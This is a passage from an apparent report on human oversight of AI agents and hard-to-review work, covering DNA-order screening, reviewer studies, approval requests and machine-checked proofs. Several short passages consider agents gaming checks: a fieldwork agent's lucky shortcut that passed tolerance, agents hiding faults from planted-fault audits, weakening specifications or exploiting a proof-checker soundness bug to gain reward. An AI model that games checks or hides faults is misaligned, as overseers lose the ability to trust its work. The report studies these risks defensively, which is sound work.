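Suppose m is 6, so that 99.8 per cent of copies are folded, and two changes each reduce m by 3. Either change alone leaves 95 per cent folded, and a laboratory might well record it as harmless. Both together reduce m to zero, and only half the copies are folded. Adding the separate losses would predict a fall of 9 percentage points, but the actual fall is 50.

Nobody can test every combination of replacements, even in a short protein. The beta chain has 146 amino acids, and each could be replaced by any of 19 others. A laboratory can measure the 2,774 single replacements, but there are also 3.8 million pairs and 3.5 billion sets of three.

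### How well models predict the effects

*Variant effect predictors* are computer models that estimate how much a change damages a protein. Many compare versions of the protein from different species. If a position has the same amino acid in people, mice and fish, replacing it is probably harmful.

These models are hard to test fairly because they may have been trained on the same patient records that researchers later use to score them. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays*, reduced this problem by comparing 97 predictors with laboratory measurements on 36 human proteins. The measurements came from *deep mutational scanning*, in which researchers make thousands of versions of one protein and measure how well each works. The predictors that agreed best with these measurements also tended to be best at separating harmful variants from harmless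 ones in patients, which is encouraging because the two tests use different kinds of evidence.

*Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* also found that modern predictors and laboratory tests mostly agree about the variants that matter to clinicians. Strong disagreements revealed weaknesses in both methods, so a supervisor can't simply assume that the laboratory result is right.

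A variant can have several effects, which makes it harder to judge. *Phenotypic pleiotropy of missense variants in human B cell confinement receptor P2RY8* describes tests of nearly every possible amino acid replacement in a protein that helps keep certain immune cells in place. The researchers measured how much of the protein reached the cell surface, how the cells moved and how they multiplied. Some variants' effects on movement didn't match their effects on multiplication. A single "damage" score would hide that difference, and a laboratory that measured only one of the three would miss it.

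A model with good average accuracy can also give a reviewer many wrong answers. Suppose one change in 100 is harmful, and a model catches 90 per cent of harmful changes but wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 changes, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only one flag in twelve is correct. When a doctor already suspects a particular gene, the chance that a change in it is harmful is much higher than one in 100. The same model is therefore more useful in a clinic than in a search that starts without a suspected gene.

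Direct measurement is growing quickly. *The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics*, a review of how genes affect people's response to drugs, cites a study of 500,000 variants across more than 500 parts of human proteins, and another of over 13,000 variants in the receptor for insulin. These data also improve the predictors. But most of this evidence concerns single changes to natural human proteins, so it gives little reason to trust a prediction about a new protein with many changes at once.

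### Approving a sequence from its description

The description "the human beta-globin gene with one letter changed" fits 1,332 different sequences. Some of them produce the usual protein and one causes sickle-cell anaemia, so the description fails this report's test for a safe summary. Giving the reviewer the full sequence would remove the ambiguity, but the reviewer would still need to know what the change does. In software, that information is usually somewhere in the code, but here it may not be in the sequence at all, because the effect also depends on the rest of the cell and body.

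Suppose an AI agent designs an enzyme for washing powder and reports "a known enzyme with three changes, predicted to work in cold water". A supervisor can use a computer to confirm that there are exactly three changes, but reading the sequence won't show whether the enzyme will work in cold water. The agent may not know either.

The supervisor could instead ask whether anyone has made and tested this exact enzyme, and what they did and didn't measure. Separate results for each of the three changes would not be enough, as the folding example shows. If the enzyme matches one that people have used safely for years, the supervisor can rely on that history without understanding the chemistry.

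### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem on a large scale. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company makes the physical molecule. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls this step a critical point of control, because it is where a digital design becomes biological material.

Screening has two main parts. Software compares the order with known *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the order. If the software flags an order, the customer check helps distinguish a vaccine laboratory from someone with no good reason to want the material. The supplier keeps records so that investigators can trace an order later.

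This is oversight by summary, since a person at the company may see little more than "no match, known university". The match result shows only whether the DNA resembles anything that experts already consider dangerous, which is easier to determine than what the DNA will do. The comparison draws on decades of research that no reviewer could repeat for each order. The customer check adds information that isn't in the sequence. A 2025 study in *Science* found gaps in screening for proteins that AI had redesigned. Developers then improved the tools, and *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) confirmed that the updated tools were effective in tests.

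Each supplier pays for its own screening, but everyone benefits, so RAND warns that even companies that see the value of screening may lose the incentive to invest in it. This is a common argument for making screening compulsory.

The United States has moved furthest towards that. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Suppliers must use screening software that the standards institute NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that verified software hasn't authorised. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect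 in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Independent verification is an improvement because a buyer can't judge the quality of a supplier's screening from the supplier's own description of it. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a later administration could change it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers all suppliers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, together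 with scientists and DNA manufacturers, had already called for compulsory screening.

Screening is voluntary in the United Kingdom, where the government published guidance in October 2024 on checking customers and sequences. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require these checks and the reporting of suspicious orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

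As of June 2026, the European Union had no law on these purchases (Euronews, 2026). The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. National rules may matter less if large markets set the standard. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements so they can sell in the United States.

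### Watching for natural changes

Screening orders can't catch mutations that arise naturally. Pathogens make copying mistakes as they multiply. Most make little difference, but a few small ones can alter how a disease spreads. To learn which ones matter, public-health bodies rely more on surveillance than on prediction. Laboratories collect samples from patients or sewage, read the genetic sequences, and track which versions are becoming more common.

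Suppose laboratories sequence 1,000 virus samples a week, and one version appears in 10 of them, then 20, then 40. Officials have reason to look closely even if no biologist can explain what is different about it. To rule out other causes of the rise, such as one large gathering, they compare several regions and check the trend against hospital records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies identified new variants of concern largely in this way.

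Surveillance doesn't require a theory of what each letter in a genome does, but it works only where someone is collecting samples. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring systems failed in several respects, and call for systems that are continuously ready.

European lawmakers faced the same choice between prediction and monitoring for microbes that people modify and release on purpose, for example in farming. The European Commission had proposed to exempt some of them from monitoring after release. The campaign group Save Our Seeds reports in *GM microbes* (2026) that the European Parliament voted in November 2026 to keep monitoring for all of them. The group argues that the effects of a release are hard to predict and to reverse. If they are hard to reverse, monitoring could reveal a harmful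 release without giving anyone a way to undo it.

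## What people catch when they oversee AI agents

Much of the work people give AI agents is easier to judge than a change to a genome. A programmer can see that a billing program ignores refunds, for example, but only if they look at the right line. Zhu and Cai pointed out that someone who approves only the plan can't catch a wrong value in a command, but may miss the step that matters when shown every step.

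Reviewers miss a decisive detail for three main reasons. It may be absent from what they see, they may overlook it, or they may notice it without understanding what it means. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, a longer report can include details that a shorter one omits, but it also makes each detail easier to overlook.

### Silent faults in short programs

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent that edited the files directly. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a fault that the check missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

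Participants readily spotted the faults that made the check fail. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (those that didn't make it fail) with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. In one case, a program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

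In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. Six of these participants did only the compulsory check, 23 added only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and five tested for a different problem. In another five failures, the participant's own test gave a wrong result, but they didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

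It is hard to say how many of the 34 were omissions rather than oversights. The message that the checks had passed didn't mention the fault, but the faulty code was also on the participant's screen, and it is impossible to tell from the records who read the code carefully.

In 79 per cent of cases where participants missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better sign, because participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

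The success rate also varied from 8 per cent for one task to 75 per cent for another, which limits what extra reviewers can achieve. If two people each have an independent 75 per cent chance of catching a fault, at least one will catch it 94 per cent of the time. With an 8 per cent chance each, five reviewers would catch it only 34 per cent of the time.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group had only six people, but it fits older research on automation, which found that people monitor a reliable system less closely.

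The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the faults, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing was at stake. Professional reviewers may do better on code they care about, but they face much longer programs.

### When the detail is missing from what people see

Sometimes an agent gets the right result, and the omitted detail is how it did so. Passi and Singh describe such a case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists give agents ordinary research tasks. The lab team runs the agents under fixed conditions without watching them continuously, then examines the outputs and logs to judge whether a scientist would accept the method.

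In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

Suppose five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres a second. Their average speed is 10, which is also the speed of the third fly. An agent that uses only the third fly's speed, instead of averaging all five, gets the right answer, but it would have got 4 if it had used the first fly. A reviewer who sees only "average speed 10, within tolerance" can't tell whether the agent used the accepted method or was lucky.

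The team discovered the shortcut by reconstructing what the agent had done. Passi and Singh call this oversight practice *post-hoc auditing*. They also describe *real-time monitoring*, which means watching an agent while it works, and *steering*, which means setting its instructions, limits and permissions before it starts.

They argue that all three practices depend on four conditions. Overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, observe enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, developers had put the most effort into intervention, such as stop buttons and approval requests, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a stop button doesn't help much if the overseer doesn't know anything is wrong. Their evidence is detailed cases, so it shows how oversight fails but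 not how often.

The way to fix an omission is to show the missing information in a form that suits the task. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that an agent that builds a data-processing program could supply a short file explaining how it handled missing values, while one that designs a web page should show the page itself. In the fly task, a table with one row per fly would have made the shortcut obvious.

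Such a table should come from the recorded data, since Passi and Singh warn that a model's own explanation of its steps can be incomplete or wrong. Someone also has to know which table to ask for. Steering the model by specifying the method in advance can help, but a person who has to spell out every step loses much of the benefit of delegating.

Experienced developers often settle for less information than they could get. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed some who treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. These developers also had reason to avoid full reviews, because an agent asked to fix one problem might change other parts of the program, and they would then have to review everything again.

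### When people overlook what is in front of them

In a task at the same laboratory, an agent labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air, which required lining up measurements from two files. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another common language, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label can shift by one frame of video, even though the program still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

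That graph is complete, but the shift is too small for most people to notice. A short program that compared the frame numbers in the two files would find it every time. When a check is this exact, automating it is better than asking people to concentrate harder.

People also overlook things because there is too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The answer was two city names, but reading all the messages would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. Most of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

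Approval requests are supposed to solve this by showing people one action at a time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

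One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight ordinary actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. People in the third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How people gave permission | Participants | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
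|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The group that set rules did worst, mainly because people rarely committed to a decision in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan's data don't show why they approved more than the other groups. The comparison is also weaker than it would be in a fully randomised experiment, because Yan later recruited extra people for that group alone.

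Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the group's block rate was 68 per cent. But 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

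*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects earlier evidence on why people approve things they shouldn't. *Approval fatigue* sets in when requests are so frequent that users stop paying attention to them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own.

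Asking for approval less often could reduce fatigue, and 11 of the 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw ten requests blocked no more than people who saw 18. Participants typically finished in about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measures such as regular breaks and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They suggest planting known faults to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. If a reviewer catches six real faults and 12 of 20 planted ones, the catch rate is about 60 per cent, so there were probably about ten real faults, of which four remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. It would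 be too optimistic if an agent deliberately hid a fault.

### When people see the detail but do not understand it

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants produced evidence of a silent fault 35 times and misread it in five of those cases. Better displays and fewer approval requests would not have helped in those five. The relevant skill was programming, with beginners fixing 17 per cent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

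The first remedy is therefore to choose reviewers who understand the subject. A second is to turn the detail into a result that more people can interpret. Someone who can't follow the billing code can still see that a £50 charge and a £50 refund shouldn't leave the customer owing £50. Feedback may also help. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent faults in the first half of the session and, after seeing how their earlier programs had done, 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory check, but their checks were better targeted. Some of that improvement may have come from practice.

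Mitchell and colleagues worry more about the long run. They argue that people who delegate work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it. Their argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees reported something similar on a smaller scale. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because an agent had written the code.

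If developers train a model on approvals from tired reviewers, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Reviewers would then scrutinise its work even less, and the next round of training would rely on worse judgements.

The evidence that overseeing AI does people lasting harm is weaker than the evidence that they miss things. Much of it comes from self-reports or from studies of other activities, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The fieldwork, the developer interviews and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues also share an author, Samir Passi, so they are not fully independent. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent asks permission to act and then carries on. They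 recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which seems sensible even if the harm turns out to be modest.

When nobody has the necessary knowledge, as with many changes to a genome, practice and training don't help, and reviewers have to rely on tests.

### What human reviewers add

People are often good at judging whether an action serves their aims. In Yan's experiment, 27 of the 34 people who reviewed every action refused to let the agent announce their travels publicly. They didn't need technical knowledge to decide whether they wanted other people to know.

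Reviewers can also notice that a piece of work doesn't make sense as a whole. Before the biology laboratory's lead researcher accepts labels for a fly's leg movements, he looks at a graph of the left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and saves him from reading a long table of coordinates, though it wouldn't reveal a shift of one frame. Someone Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed saw an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later. A reviewer who remembers the project's purpose can spot that inconsistency even if each part works by itself.

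*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from earlier research. Operators have caught errors by automated systems, but people have also overruled systems that were right. In one promising arrangement, the machine narrows the possible answers to a short list that contains the right one with a known probability. If more than one answer remains, a person chooses among them, which is a small decision they are equipped to make. On some tasks, people chose more accurately when restricted to the list.

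### What the law and expert guidance require

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are also expected to stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Private users have no such duty. The law gives little detail on technical design, so the maker has to work out which measures are appropriate.

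These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Ordinary coding agents generally fall outside both groups.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI effectively need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day may have the knowledge and a stop button but be too bored to keep paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who benefit from approving the work shouldn't oversee it.

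In 2026, an international group of more than 100 experts convened by Singapore accepted that people can't approve every action of an agent that works for a long time. They recommended human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, overseers can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches and use other AI systems to help. Organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Some users of Anthropic's agents already seem to work this way. In the company's data, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often.

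This is sensible for payments, deletions and public messages, which software can recognise, but an altered comparison sign in a routine edit wouldn't trigger a request. A good record doesn't solve that problem either, because even after a thousand sound edits, the next one could contain a rare or deliberate fault.

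## Machine-checked proof in place of reading

A *machine-checked proof* is a proof that a program meets its *specification* (an exact statement of what the program must do), in which a small trusted program has verified every step. An AI can write both the program and the proof. A person reads the specification, but the proof can make much of a reviewer's other reading unnecessary, even when an agent may have hidden a fault.

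### How one line can cover every file

Suppose an AI writes a program that compresses files and another that restores them. The specification might be a single line:

for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x.

Nobody can establish this by testing every file, since there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different files of 1,000 bytes alone. A proof can cover them all by following how a file is built up.

A simple compressor replaces each run of repeated characters with a count and the character, so "aaab" becomes "3a 1b". An empty file comes back empty after compression and decompression. Now suppose some file comes back intact, and we add one character to the front of it. If the character matches the first run, the compressor raises that run's count by one, and the decompressor prints one more copy. Otherwise, the compressor starts a new run with a count of one, and the decompressor prints the character once.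 Either way, the longer file also comes back intact. Any file can be built from an empty one by adding characters this way, so the specification holds for all files.

But suppose the AI stored each count in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. In a run of 256 identical characters, the count wraps round to zero and the decompressor prints nothing. A million random test files would almost certainly contain no such run. But the proof fails, because adding one to a count of 255 gives zero instead of 256, and the checker rejects any proof that skips this case. The person who read the specification didn't need to suspect the fault or know how the program stores numbers.

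AI agents wrote the large proofs described below in two systems, Lean and Rocq. Each has a *kernel*, a small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A false step fails even if a deceptive AI wrote a persuasive explanation of it. In a debate between AIs, by contrast, the judge sees only the step that the critic disputes.

If the proof-checking kernel works correctly, any program with an accepted proof meets its specification, so an overseer can rely on the summary "the kernel accepted the proof" for that one question. A hash can then confirm that the program on a machine is the one in the proof. The overseer learns less from a failed attempt, since the program may be faulty or the AI may not have been good enough to find a proof.

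For decades, the main obstacle to machine-checked proof was the amount of expert work it required. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines that took years of expert work to verify. Such work did produce unusually reliable software. In 2011, researchers used about six years of computing time to test CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions). They found no cases where the version then under development produced wrong code, but they found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

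AI has made proofs much faster to produce. Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describe a proof about part of the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. AI has also made proofs more necessary. Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that when agents write programs, people understand those programs less well and need another way to be sure the programs are correct.

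### No crash for any input

A *fuzz test* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests on widely used open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a verification firm, used Claude to replace fuzz tests with proofs for 123 libraries (collections of code that other programs rely on). Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

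Each proof starts from an existing fuzz test, which shows that the program didn't crash on the inputs tried. The proof extends this to every input under 64 MB, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the programs always exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code because it should always be true). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

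The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. A proof about source code would not rule out a fault introduced by the compiler. Proofs at this level require a lot of detail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

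The guarantee holds only if the program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory. The processor must be a RISC-V design, and both it and Linux must behave as the researchers' model describes. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed in data, so a fault that only other parts of a library can reach would remain. The guarantee also does not cover wrong answers, so a date library that gave the wrong weekday for 29 February without crashing would satisfy it.

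Claude also found faults that years of fuzz testing had missed. OpenNET reports hundreds, including one in libexpat, a library that reads a common document format, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its memory. Claude wrote patches for the faults it found. The proofs for those libraries apply to the patched code, so people running the old version don't get the guarantee. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it couldn't prove correct.

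Memory errors are worth ruling out, since Heartbleed was one, but an altered comparison sign in a login check wouldn't normally cause a crash. A proof can catch that change only if the specification says who may log in. OpenNET also reports a fuller proof of this kind, in which Anthropic showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows the published standard for its format.

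Most servers don't use RISC-V processors, but the method also works for other designs. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic announced a similar proof for the much more common x86 design, covering the whole run of a program under Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, concedes that x86 is notably harder to model.

### Signal's security, down to the processor's instructions

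Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious specification for a smaller body of code. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and other programs use its encryption library, libsignal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved four security properties of the library's compiled code:

- *Handshake secrecy* means that an outsider can't learn the key that two phones agree on when they first connect.
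- *Authentication* means that each phone is communicating with the person it is supposed to be communicating with.
- *Forward secrecy* means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security* means that after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the phones have exchanged new keys.

Cryptographers had long proved properties like these for designs on paper, but Debian's keys showed that a faulty program can ruin a sound design. Earlier proofs about Signal's code were narrower. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run whenever Signal's engineers change the code, to catch changes that might make it crash. Those proofs cover only the core of one new component. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely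 used implementation.

One AI agent drafted the specifications with human guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as over three million lines, while the technical report gives about 6.5 million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, made up of the specifications and a model of how a common type of ARM processor behaves.

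At 200 lines an hour for six hours a day, one person would need more than 20 years to read 6.5 million lines, but about 22 working days to read 26,000. Even 26,000 lines is far longer than the summaries supervisors usually read. But the processor model can be reused for other programs, so the next project should have less new material to check.

The researchers also tested whether their specification was strict enough. The German news article *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that they put two old bugs that had been fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure, which is stronger evidence than failing to prove it secure. Two known bugs are a small sample, but the test shows that the specification excludes at least some faults that programmers have made.

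The proofs don't cover everything a Signal user relies on. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that they concern a test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal. They also don't prevent someone from reading the screen over the user's shoulder. Proofs about encryption assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Signal's handshake adds post-quantum methods to the older curve, Curve25519, but still uses the curve to confirm identities. If Valsorda's suspicion about such curves is right, the proofs remain logically valid, but one of their assumptions may be false.

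### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A compressor and decompressor that both leave every file unchanged satisfy the compression specification but save no space. The specification also doesn't cover damaged files that the compressor never produced, though a stranger may send one to the decompressor.

An omission like this can be dangerous when an AI agent is trying hard to reach a goal. Suppose a bank tells an agent to make its database faster. The database normally saves each payment to disk before confirming it, which is slow. The agent changes it to confirm payments while they are still only in working memory. This makes it much faster, and it passes every test because none of the tests includes a power failure. A proof that "every read returns the latest write" might also succeed if the specification doesn't cover power failures. The bank also needs to require that every confirmed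 payment survive a power failure at any moment. People who know databases would probably include this requirement, but someone who saw only "faster, and all tests pass" might not think of it.

An AI that writes its own specification can also get it wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a study in which Cornish and colleagues gave an AI the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). The AI's formal version declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an if-then statement with an impossible condition is always true, so the false claim became provable. Another study they cite found that 89.5 per cent of the formal statements one agent wrote were valid Lean code, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but these figures come from other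 researchers.

They also warn that an agent may prove something about its own description of a program instead of the program itself. In one test, researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a system that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines. Its model was essentially the textbook version of the method and had little to do with etcd's code. Anthropic and DeepMind avoided this problem by working from the compiled instructions.

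An agent whose reward depends on finding a proof has a reason to weaken the specification, so people should approve the specification before the agent starts on the proof, as they did for Signal. They can also plant faults and see whether the proof still succeeds, or ask for an example that meets the specification's conditions. No whole number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so asking for an example would have exposed that mistake. For a common format like zlib's, they can use a public standard that many engineers have already examined.

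The trusted text can still be long. In the 1970s, critics of program proofs argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people read, discuss and reuse it, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs of programs. Kernels have largely resolved this complaint by checking the proofs, so nobody has to read them. But people still have to read and discuss the specifications.

### What "checked in Lean" means

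Mathematicians have begun to face the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out questions to ask before concluding that a result is correct because Lean accepted it.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is an integer of at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but doesn't exclude zero, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

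People would notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. The mistake about 3ˣ = 5 is worse because it makes the statement easier to prove. Somebody will investigate when a proof fails because the specification is too strict, but there is no failure to investigate when a weak specification lets the proof succeed.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and so doesn't prove it. One paper addresses a problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

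Even an expert may find it hard to check the statement being proved. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who says they have carefully checked that the most unusual groups are defined correctly. He thinks the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof succeeded. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list, since a wrong entry would probably make it false. A successful proof would be much weaker evidence that "the program never crashes" is the right statement to prove, because that is also true of many useless programs.

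Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in isolation at first, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. Anyone is free to repeat the check, but few people own such a powerful machine.

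Lean also lets authors assume statements without proving them, so a reader should run the single command that lists every assumption a theorem depends on.

### When the checker is wrong

In 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have a *soundness bug*, a fault that can make a checker accept a proof of something false. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a single contradiction, so an author who found such a fault could "prove" that an unsafe program was safe.

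Honest authors are unlikely to use a fault like this by accident, because they build proofs from ideas they believe. An AI rewarded for every accepted proof is more of a concern, since it may try anything that gets past the checker. The record of human-written proofs in Lean is therefore only partial evidence about AI-written ones.

A kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and programmers have written independent checkers for Lean's proofs. A false proof would have to get past all of them, which is unlikely unless they share a mistake. Proofs are also easy to recheck. After developers fix a kernel, anyone can run it on the old proofs and see which ones fail. A company that learns its human reviewers were careless last year can't redo their work nearly as easily.

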